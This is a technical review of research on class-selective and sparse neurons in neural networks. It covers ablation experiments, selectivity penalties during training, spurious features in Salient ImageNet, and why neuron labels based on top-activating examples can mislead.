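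Most recent language models use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which rarely output exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore measured the largest share of activations they could set to zero, starting with the smallest, while keeping at least 99% of the model's original accuracy. They call this share the "critical sparsity". For the neurons' final outputs, it rose from 50% in the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 74% in the 27-billion-parameter version, and from 44% to 52% between one and eight billion parameters in the Llama 3 family. The Qwen2.5 models followed a less regular upward trend, and the results varied considerably from task to task.

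Critical sparsity measures how much activity a model can lose with little effect on its performance, not how many neurons are silent. A weakly active neuron may carry information that the tasks do not need or that other neurons duplicate. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the largest Gemma 3 model tolerated the removal of about 51% of the inputs to a feed-forward block, close to the 53% it tolerated for the gates. These inputs have not passed through the block's activation function, so this tolerance is not specific to neurons that switch on and off.

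Some of the findings about ReLU probably also apply to GELU and SiLU. Li and colleagues trained the language model BERT with GELU and found that the weighted sums shifted towards negative values, much as they did with ReLU. Both GELU and SiLU are close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so many outputs should be small. Unlike ReLU, they have no natural boundary between active and inactive neurons, so a researcher has to choose a threshold, and the choice affects how many neurons count as active.

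### Which inputs activate the same neurons?

Most of these studies measure how many neurons fire, which reveals little about what the active neurons have in common, since two tokens with equal counts could activate entirely different neurons. Cetin and colleagues compared the counts for different tokens in their lightly penalised model. Fragments of web links such as "doi" and "nih", and the beginnings of contractions such as "doesn", activated the fewest neurons. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated some of the most, as did the first few tokens of a text. They suggest that the model uses more neurons where a token is informative or the context is missing.

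Wild and Anderson measured how often neurons fire within a sequence of 512 tokens, counting only neurons that fired at least once in that sequence. In the first layer, the median neuron fired on 13.5% of the tokens, and a tenth of the neurons fired on at least 94.6%. In the fifth layer, the median was 0.5%, or two or three tokens. They suggest that later layers use more specific features, but a rarely active neuron could also respond to several unrelated things.

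Szatkowski and colleagues compared which neurons were active at different steps in LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. They measured the overlap between two steps as the number of neurons active at both divided by the number active at either. The overlap between neighbouring steps stayed fairly stable, but the overlap with the first step fell rapidly. Because they compared steps within the same text, the result does not show whether different texts on the same subject activate the same neurons.

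A more direct test would compare this overlap for pairs of inputs from the same class and from different classes. If two inputs each activated a random 3% of the neurons, the overlap would be about 1.5%. Neurons that fire for nearly every input would raise the overlap for all pairs, so the test should measure the difference in overlap between the two kinds of pair. Repeating the test on Li and colleagues' random-label networks, with the images grouped by their real classes, would show how much of that difference depends on meaningful labels.

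## Do networks depend on their class-selective neurons?

Even if images of the same class reliably activate the same neurons, the network may not need those neurons to recognise the class. Researchers test this by deleting neurons from a trained network and measuring how much worse it performs, or by discouraging class selectivity during training and checking whether the network learns just as well.

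Researchers usually delete, or ablate, a neuron by setting its output to zero on every input. This measures how much one particular network relies on the neuron, but a small effect is hard to interpret because other neurons may do the same job. In the theory of Min, Zhu and Vidal, a class with 50 neurons has 50 scaled copies of one detector. If the copies contribute equally, deleting one lowers the score for the class by 2%, even though every copy is perfectly selective. But deleting one of the few strong class neurons in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks should remove most of the signal for its class.

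Penalising selectivity during training avoids the problem of copies, because the penalty applies to all the neurons at once. It tests whether a network can learn the task without selective neurons. But a network that succeeds may have learned a different solution, so an ordinary network may still depend on its selective neurons.

### Selectivity and average performance

Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons from three ReLU networks: a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they treated each channel, meaning all the outputs of one filter, as a single neuron. They deleted neurons by setting them to zero because fixing them at their average activation did more damage.

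On MNIST, a neuron's class selectivity index barely predicted how much deleting that neuron affected the test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095, and for many highly selective neurons, deletion had almost no effect. On CIFAR10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than the others.

Differences between layers could explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rose with depth, while deletions did more damage in early layers, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the CIFAR10 layers separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

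The index undervalues neurons that carry a little information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which captures this information, and got similar results.

They also deleted growing numbers of neurons in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR10 networks with the same architecture, the five that generalised best tolerated deletion better than the five that generalised worst. So heavy dependence on individual neurons is not evidence that those neurons have learned something useful about the images.

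### Damage to a single class

Average accuracy can hide serious damage to one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted single channels from AlexNet and ResNet18 and measured each class's accuracy separately. They trained the networks on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene.

One channel in an AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, these two losses together lower the average by only about 0.1 percentage points. Deleting a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%.

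For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer of this AlexNet, deleting the channel reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by over 10%. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, since some class will always do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also deleted random directions in activation space, each of which combines many channels. These deletions did less damage to the worst-affected class, so chance alone does not explain the result.

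Selectivity poorly predicted the effect on overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it did predict the largest drop for a single class. To see whether it also predicts which class will suffer most, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the channels of three AlexNets and tested it on two others. The classifier used each channel's selectivity for every class and identified the worst-affected class for 38% of the channels, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most channels.

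In a further experiment, the researchers searched for the channels whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing the five most important lowered it by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference. This shows that each class depends heavily on a small group of channels. It doesn't show that those channels are selective, because the search chose them by how much damage their removal caused.

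The concentration also depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, switching off a random half of the layer's channels at each training step. Deleting any one channel after training then did much less damage to its worst-affected class. With dropout, accuracy was 2% lower and fewer channels matched a concept that people had labelled in the images.

Switching off class-specific neurons can even improve accuracy for other classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested this in a general-purpose audio model. On a dataset of musical genres, the researchers switched off 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz, and accuracy improved for country and pop. They suggest that the model had misclassified some recordings because it relied too heavily on these neurons. On a dataset of emotional speech, switching off the targeted neurons lowered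 accuracy for anger and happiness but changed it only slightly for the other classes.

Targeting one class is harder when many classes share a layer. *UnAct* (2026) describes a method that makes an image classifier forget a class by weakening the channels most active for it. As more classes shared the same 512 channels, the selected channels captured less of the activity for the unwanted class and more for the others. The ratio of the first to the second fell from 4.38 to 2.54.

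### Training with less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos argued that deletion cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore added the selectivity index to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

They averaged the index over the channels in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

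They trained three convolutional networks, with 20 runs for each setting. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Normal mean selectivity | Reduced to | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
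| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | fell by about 1 point |

These networks needed much less selectivity than they normally learned. ResNet18 performed better with less selectivity, and its accuracy declined only when mean selectivity fell to about 0.10 or below.

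Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest strength tested. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. The reward also produced many dead neurons in ResNet20, which could have explained its lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, and accuracy still fell sharply even though no neurons died.

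The effect depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity only in the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. Penalising it only in the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse. Selective neurons therefore seem more useful near the output, where the network has to produce a class.

Selectivity affects accuracy on altered images as well as ordinary ones. In a follow-up study, Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with less selectivity coped better with naturalistic image corruptions but worse with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

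### A role early in training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. It tracks selectivity over 90 passes through ImageNet in ten ResNet-50 networks, each of which has four successive groups of layers. Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first pass, within about 2,000 training batches. It fell again over the next few passes in the first three groups but stayed high, at about 0.7, in the last.

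The researchers then deleted channels at different stages of training, either from most to least selective or at random. Deleting selective channels did more damage early in training than later in the first and third groups, but the trend was less clear in the second. Random deletions did about the same damage throughout training.

But in those three groups, deleting random channels did more damage than deleting selective ones at every stage. The early deletions therefore show only that selective channels mattered more early on than they did later. Deleting selective channels did more damage than deleting random ones only in the last group. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers, but they deleted channels one at a time. Deleting many together also removes copies of a channel, which may explain the difference.

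Ranadive and colleagues next penalised selectivity in the first three groups, with α = −20. Accuracy was substantially lower than in ordinary training when the penalty applied from the start, but almost normal when it began after one to five passes. They conclude that selectivity is most important during the first pass.

The penalty may have harmed early learning in another way. At a mean selectivity of 0.35, it adds 7 to the loss. An untrained classifier that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the penalty would initially be about as large as the classification loss. Much of the early training could then go into reducing selectivity instead of learning to classify. With α = −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference.

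The network also recovered from the damage when the researchers removed the penalty after four passes, catching up by about the twentieth. It never caught up when they kept the penalty for all 60 passes. Early selectivity may therefore speed up learning without being necessary for good final accuracy.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons begin as shortcuts. Early in training, the first and last layers had similar activity, which the researchers take as a sign that the network was behaving almost like a linear one. The layers could then learn simple class features together, with later layers reusing those from earlier ones. Rewarding selectivity more strongly in the first few passes made performance worse, as did discouraging it.

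### Where the class information goes

A network with unselective neurons still has to distinguish the classes, so it must encode class information somewhere. Suppose two neurons respond to classes A and B in one of two ways.

| | Neuron 1 on A, B | Neuron 2 on A, B | Selectivity index of each | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 on A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, −1 |
| Unselective | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 0.05 | 1, −1 |

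The difference between the neurons identifies the class equally well in both cases. A ReLU neuron in the next layer with weights of 1 and −1 would fire only for class A. A network could therefore reduce a penalty on selectivity by adding a constant to all its activations, or by rotating the class information into combinations of neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. First, they compared layers using canonical correlation analysis, a measure that ignores rotations and constant shifts. Except at the weakest penalty in ResNet18, penalised networks differed from ordinary ones more than from one another, so the penalty had done more than rotate or shift the activity. But it could also have moved some class information into combinations of neurons.

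For the second test, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. Stronger penalties lowered this maximum, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations of neurons too. But the maximum was always higher than the selectivity of the individual neurons, and the penalty hardly changed it in the last two convolutional layers.

An average over all directions can also hide a few selective ones. If 10 directions in a layer of 512 each had an index of 1 and the other 502 had an index of 0.1, the average would be only 0.12. The experiments therefore show that accurate networks can have much less selectivity overall, but not that they can be accurate without selective combinations of neurons. The output neurons of any accurate classifier are class-selective combinations of the last hidden layer's neurons.

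### Recent deletion tests

Studies from 2026 show that large models can depend heavily on a few neurons, although the studies do not measure class selectivity. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) switched off 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total. Performance fell by 17.8% when these were the neurons whose impact differed most between examples from a target task and random text. Switching off neurons with a high average impact, or neurons chosen at random, made almost no difference. The selection score measured each neuron's impact, not just how strongly it responded, so the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues may not be real.

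*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) deleted "Rosetta neurons", which have closely matching counterparts in another model. Pythia-160M, a small language model, has 2,672 of them among its 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Deleting them made the model much worse at predicting text than deleting the same number of other neurons from the same layers did.

The order of deletion can determine which network looks more robust. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared two networks that learned to add numbers modulo 31, one that relied mostly on a few neurons and one that relied on its neurons evenly. The researchers conclude that the even network tolerates deletion better. But when they removed the neurons with the smallest output weights first, the concentrated network kept over 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the even one. A sparse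 layer could likewise look fragile or robust depending on whether its most active or least active neurons are deleted first.

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents to play Atari games using fixed, random image filters followed by trainable ReLU layers. In agents that played Pong, the first trainable layer was sparse, with only 1 to 11 of its 64 neurons active. Three of these agents, with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons, had average scores of 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7. Deleting all the active neurons lowered each score to −21, the level of random play.

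The same happened in ordinary agents with all 64 neurons active, as expected, because the deletion removed the layer's entire output. Norton also reports that the active neurons suffice without the inactive ones. The results show that a few neurons can provide everything an agent needs, but Pong has no classes, and deleting all the active neurons together does not show which of them matter.

### What carries over to Forward-Forward ensembles

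Tosato and colleagues describe ensembles by their activity and leave pruning based on them to future work. Average accuracy can obscure the loss of a single class in their networks too, but less so because there are only ten classes. Misclassifying every seven would lower accuracy on MNIST by about 10 percentage points.

The weak link between selectivity and importance may not hold in sparse networks, because the networks in which it was found were mostly dense. In the ResNet20 networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained, most channels responded to over 80% of images, even when a reward for selectivity had lowered accuracy by 5 points. A channel counts as responding if it is active anywhere in the image, so activity at each position may have been sparser. By contrast, in the first Forward-Forward layer on MNIST, a small group of neurons produces most of the activity on each image, and the ensembles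 for different digits do not overlap.

Goodness also makes the network's choice depend directly on its active neurons. Suppose 12 neurons in a later layer each have an activation of 1 when an image of a seven is paired with the label 7, which gives a goodness of 12. With the label 1, a different group gives a goodness of 9. Deleting one of the 12 neurons lowers the goodness for 7 to 11, so the network still chooses 7, but deleting four lowers it to 8, so the network chooses 1. Deletion could also correct some errors, because a neuron that fires for nines with the label 7 raises the goodness of the wrong answer.

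In such a sparse layer, deleting the whole ensemble for sevens will almost certainly hurt performance on sevens more than deleting the same number of random neurons. A random choice of 12 neurons from 1,000 would include 0.14 of the 12 ensemble neurons on average, and most of the others would be nearly silent on sevens anyway. A fairer test would compare neurons that are equally active on sevens but differ in how strongly they respond to other digits. If deleting the more selective neurons hurt performance on sevens more, selectivity would predict a neuron's importance even after accounting for its activity.

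Forward-Forward networks might also need selective neurons more than the networks of Leavitt and Morcos do. A first-layer neuron's weighted sums for a seven and a three with their correct labels have the same total as its sums with the labels swapped, as with the objects and contexts in the task of Jarvis and colleagues. If the neuron responds with a strength of 1 to both correct pairings, its sums for the wrong pairings must also add up to 2. Whether those sums are 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or any other split, they contribute at least 2 to squared goodness, and the correct pairings contribute exactly 2. The neuron therefore cannot help the layer favour the correct labels for these two pictures unless it responds more strongly to one correctly labelled picture than to the other.

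This argument covers only the first layer and does not depend on neurons responding to only one digit. But it suggests that penalising selectivity could be harmful in Forward-Forward training, even though it does little harm in convolutional networks. The penalty would be easy to add, since each layer could calculate it from its own activity. The early shortcuts that Ranadive and colleagues propose are less likely to apply to Forward-Forward networks, because they depend on early and late layers learning together, and each Forward-Forward layer learns on its own.

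## What does a neuron that fires for one class tell us?

A neuron can fire for one class and be needed to recognise that class, even though it detects something else. For example, photographs of drakes (male ducks) usually show water, so a neuron that responds to water would fire for most drakes. Deleting it might make the network miss some of them, but "drake" would be the wrong label for the neuron.

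The neuron's selectivity also depends on which other classes are in the dataset. In a dataset of drakes, cats and trucks, a neuron that responds to water would have a high class selectivity index. Adding swans, otters and canoes would lower the index without changing the neuron.

### Backgrounds that predict the class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, measured how often influential neurons respond to something other than the object. They call a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it only tends to appear alongside the object. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, because the neurons of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five neurons in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class's score.

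Five crowd workers then judged each of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs. They saw the five images that most strongly activated the neuron among those the network had assigned to the class, with heatmaps showing where in each image the neuron responded. They also saw copies of the images altered to increase the neuron's activation, which helped when a heatmap covered two things, such as a cougar and wires.

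The majority judged 160 of the pairs, or 14%, to be spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious neuron. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five neurons were spurious.

Singla and Feizi tested whether this matters for ordinary networks by adding mild noise to the image regions that the neurons had highlighted and giving the images to a standard ResNet-50. Without noise, it recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. The neurons that highlighted these regions belong to a different network, so the experiment shows that the ResNet-50 relies on water but not which of its own neurons detect it.

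*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the judgements to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs to be spurious, and these affected 357 classes. One neuron, which probably detects mountains, was core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes but spurious for skis, marmots and the alpine ibex. The neuron may well have a single meaning, but none of the six class labels describes it well.

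These studies chose neurons by how much they contributed to a class, not by whether they fired only for that class. The 13% of pairs that were spurious is therefore not an estimate of how often a one-class neuron has the wrong label. The other 87% are not evidence that the class label is right either, because a core feature can be any part of the object. For example, a neuron that responds to beaks would count as core for drakes.

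### Rare classes and false alarms

A neuron that responds to the right object can still be a poor detector of it. For example, a neuron might fire on 80% of the images of one class and on 2% of the images of every other class, always at the same strength. The table shows its scores on two datasets in which all classes are equally common. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that are on images of its class, and recall is the share of that class's images on which it fires. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

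| Measure | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy as a yes-or-no detector | 96% | 98% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 82% | 4% |
| F1 score | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Suppose a neuron fires on 80% of the images in its own class and 2% of all other images. Given one image from each of 1,000 classes, it fires on average 0.8 times for its own class and about 20 times (999 × 0.02) for the others, so its precision is about 4% (0.8/20.8). To reach 50% precision, it would have to fire on only 0.08% of the other images. Its accuracy is still about 98%, because almost all the images belong to other classes and the neuron is silent on 98% of those.

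*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* describes a neuron of this kind in AlexNet, with a class selectivity index of 0.92. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues called a neuron an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images shared a label, and this neuron easily meets that criterion. But those 59 images are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the sample. A lower threshold, chosen for the best balance between recall and false alarms, catches far more monarchs, but over 99% of the images above it show something else.

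In one layer of AlexNet, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons examined had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images from one class. No neuron in the three layers studied responded more strongly to every image of one class than to any other image. The closest was another monarch neuron, which responded more strongly to 8% of the monarch images than to any image of another class.

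Psychologists call a unit that separates one class perfectly from all others "localist", or a "grandmother cell". Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues had earlier found many such units in small recurrent networks, which process sequences, but only when the networks had to hold several words in memory at once. If the words activated overlapping groups of neurons, holding several at once would produce an ambiguous blend. An image classifier avoids this problem because it handles one image at a time. That could explain why AlexNet has no localist units, though its much larger size could also be the reason.

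Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, searched for localist neurons in small feed-forward networks. Each input was a string of 500 zeros and ones. Every member of a class had ones in the same block of 50 positions, and the rest of the string was mostly random. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden neurons were localist, with slightly more in ReLU networks than in sigmoid networks in general. Very few localist neurons formed when the output layer had one neuron per class, as it does in most classifiers.

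The localist neurons depended on the shared block. Their number fell as the researchers randomly switched off more of the block's ones, and reached zero when about 40% were off. A perfectly class-selective neuron may therefore detect only a shortcut, the simplest thing that examples of a class share. Gale and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to blue sky because every picture of a tank happens to include it. Their networks also formed more localist neurons when trained on fewer examples, and accidental regularities are more likely in small datasets.

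In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. They started with a correct label and made it too narrow by removing half of its positive examples at random, or too broad by adding as many wrong ones. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that have both the label and high activity, divided by the number that have either).

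Checking only the most activating inputs failed completely when the label was too broad. If a neuron fires only for cats and dogs, the label "animal" still fits every image that activates it. (This check measures precision as defined above, but Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) Most of the failures occurred because the measures handle rare concepts badly.

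The difference between a neuron's mean activation with and without the concept also failed as a measure. It often barely changed when the label was too narrow. The class selectivity index compares the same kind of averages and has the same weakness.

### What the strongest examples hide

Researchers often name a neuron after looking at a handful of inputs that activate it strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can go wrong in a language model. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The same neuron's top examples from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and its top examples from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

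Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. They agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is a randomly weighted combination of all the neurons. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

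Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between datasets. The result may be less relevant to ReLU layers, because the "neurons" in the BERT study are entries in a layer's output vector, which does not come directly from an activation function. Repeating the comparison with random directions in a ReLU layer would show how far the result applies there.

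The strongest examples can also be unrepresentative within a single dataset. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) deleted each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured the change in loss and accuracy on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on average, although this is almost nine times their share of the images. Even the top 10% of images accounted for only 31%.

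A neuron's lower activations can mean something different from its higher ones. In the same network, neuron 136 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also found that a neuron's label changes with the range of activations a researcher examines. In an example from *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), images with mid-range activations revealed a bias that the model was known to have learned, but the most activating images did not.

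Sparse activity makes this problem easier. Deleting a ReLU neuron changes nothing on inputs where it outputs zero, so if a neuron fires on 2% of the inputs, those inputs account for its entire effect. A researcher can ignore the other 98% when explaining what the neuron contributes, but still has to check both weak and strong responses.

Some researchers generate an ideal input for a neuron instead of searching a dataset, but this can mislead too. Leavitt and Morcos cite a neuron that responds to images of random noise. The generated input could be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron.

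### Why sparse neurons can have several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a neuron can have several meanings even if only a few neurons are active at a time. The paper describes a small language model from the AI company Anthropic with a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

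Superposition was one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and sparse activity seemed a way to prevent it. If only one neuron can fire at a time, a layer cannot represent features as overlapping combinations of neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models with this restriction and found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with an example of four features and one neuron, and the same reasoning works with six features and two neurons.

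Suppose each input contains one of six equally likely features, A to F, and each feature determines a different next word. The hidden layer has two neurons that can each be on or off, but at most one can be on at a time. The layer has only three states, so the network can make only three different predictions. If n features share a state, the best prediction gives each of their next words a probability of 1/n, and the cross-entropy loss for those features is ln n.

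| | Neuron 1 on | Neuron 2 on | Both off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per neuron | A | B | C, D, E, F | (4/6) ln 4 ≈ 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Two features per state | A, B | C, D | E, F | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

In the first arrangement, the network predicts perfectly for A and B but otherwise has to guess among four words. In the second, it always has to choose between two words. Cross-entropy therefore favours the polysemantic neurons. Squared error favours neither arrangement. A state that covers n features has an error of 1 − 1/n, so the average is (4/6) × (3/4) = 0.5 in the first case and also 0.5 in the second. Bricken and colleagues note that such ties can occur, but language models train on cross-entropy.

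The argument applies only when there are more features than neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons can easily give each of ten digits its own neuron. But digits are made up of strokes, loops and corners in many positions and styles, so there may still be more features than neurons.

The argument also doesn't imply that a neuron's features will be unrelated. In the example, any pairing works equally well because every feature predicts a different word. If A and B predicted the same word, a neuron could cover both without making the predictions worse. In a classifier, all the features that indicate a class lead to the same answer, so one neuron could respond to both the green head of a drake and the water around it. That neuron could be perfectly selective for the class even though it has two meanings.

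Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's random-label task is an extreme case, because each strong ReLU neuron had memorised a list of inputs that shared no feature.

### When several neurons carry one meaning

A class or feature may also correspond to a group of neurons, none of which is selective for it. A ReLU neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary in its input space, so it can separate a class at the edge of the data from all the others, but not a class that others surround.

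In a hypothetical example, nine equally common classes form a 3 × 3 grid, with centres at −1, 0 and 1 on each axis. One neuron fires when the horizontal coordinate is above −0.5, and another when it is below 0.5. Two more do the same for the vertical coordinate. Each neuron fires for six of the nine classes and has a selectivity index of only 0.23, but all four fire together only for the class in the centre. Using one of these neurons to detect that class gives an F1 score of 0.29, while requiring all four to fire gives an F1 score of 1.

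Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* for sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity using a larger set of neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs and count a group of neurons as active only when every member fires. They prove that one ReLU neuron can separate a concept only if the smallest convex regions around the concept and around all other inputs do not touch. A group can separate the concept under a weaker condition, as long as the smallest convex region around it contains no other inputs.

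They then trained sparse autoencoders on artificial clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 score rose from 0.405 with the best single neuron to 0.887 with seven. For a cluster at the edge, some autoencoders had a single neuron with a perfect score. In another, training had not produced a well-placed boundary, so the score was 0.475 with one neuron and 0.996 with three. Identifying a cluster can therefore require several neurons because of the data or because of what the network happened to learn.

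The gains were smaller on real data. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the score rose from 0.446 to 0.768 with five neurons. For sentences from one-star reviews, it rose from 0.541 to 0.590 with three. Adding neurons can lower the score, since each extra condition excludes some members of the concept along with non-members.

Some evidence also favours single neurons. In Top-K autoencoders, only the k neurons with the highest pre-activations can fire. Across both types of autoencoder, 12 of the 15 real-world concepts got their best score from a single Top-K neuron. Within ReLU autoencoders, however, 13 of the 15 needed several neurons to reach their best score. Whether a Top-K neuron fires depends on the other neurons' pre-activations, so the region where it fires can be more complicated than one side of a flat boundary. A good score for a single Top-K neuron therefore still depends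 on the others.

Finding the best neurons for a concept is also a different task from finding the best concept for those neurons. For example, a neuron might fire for all tigers and also for all cars. In another experiment with artificial clusters, Zhang and colleagues looked at concepts whose group of neurons also covered all of a second concept. In ReLU autoencoders, a different concept best described the chosen neurons in 83% of these cases.

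Sometimes no familiar concept describes what a neuron detects. Zhang and colleagues also searched autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B for neurons that detect the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most specific neuron that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these neurons closely matched their letter. The neuron for "b" also fired for "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a "b" near the start. A rule describing this neuron scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the full vocabulary. A neuron that looks polysemantic may therefore be detecting one coherent pattern that people have no word for.

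### The case for starting with class-selective neurons

Class-selective neurons are still a practical place to start because they are easy to find. For a layer of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, one pass through a labelled dataset gives all 10,000 class averages. Each candidate can be named after the class it fires for, and anyone can test that name by checking whether the neuron responds to the same class in new images. Groups of neurons are harder to find, since 1,000 neurons contain about eight trillion possible groups of five.

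Human checks can also be efficient. In the larger Salient ImageNet study, five workers judged each of 5,000 class-neuron pairs. In a second round, the majority confirmed for 95% of the pairs that the neuron highlighted the same visual feature across a sample from the class's 260 most activating images. Singla and colleagues used these judgements to produce more than a million image masks of core and spurious regions.

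A wrong label can be useful if it leads someone to look more closely. Singla and Feizi inspected the neurons that contribute most to "drake" and discovered that networks rely on water. In the deletion experiments on AlexNet, selectivity was also a rough guide to which class would be harmed most. Leavitt and Morcos, among the strongest critics of relying on selectivity, accept intuition as a starting point if it leads to a claim that an experiment could refute.

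### Tests that would justify a feature label

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that highly activating examples explain a neuron's activity only by correlation. Labelling a feature also implies causal claims. Bricken and colleagues ask that the description of when a feature is active hold on diverse inputs, including artificial ones designed to test it, and that the feature's effects on later layers be consistent with that description. The table applies these criteria and the earlier findings to a neuron that seems to detect drakes.

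| Test | Result that would support the label "drake" |
|---|---|
| Record the neuron's activity on all images, with classes as common as they are in use | high F1 score or correlation with the presence of drakes |
| Repeat the measurement on a separate dataset | the same label still fits best |
| Show drakes on grass, and water without drakes | the neuron fires for the drakes and not for the water |
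| Replace the drake in an image but keep the background | the neuron stops firing |
| Raise or lower the neuron's activity | the network's score for "drake" changes in the same direction, and more than its scores for other classes |
| Compare the neuron with small groups and random directions | no group or direction fits the label much better |

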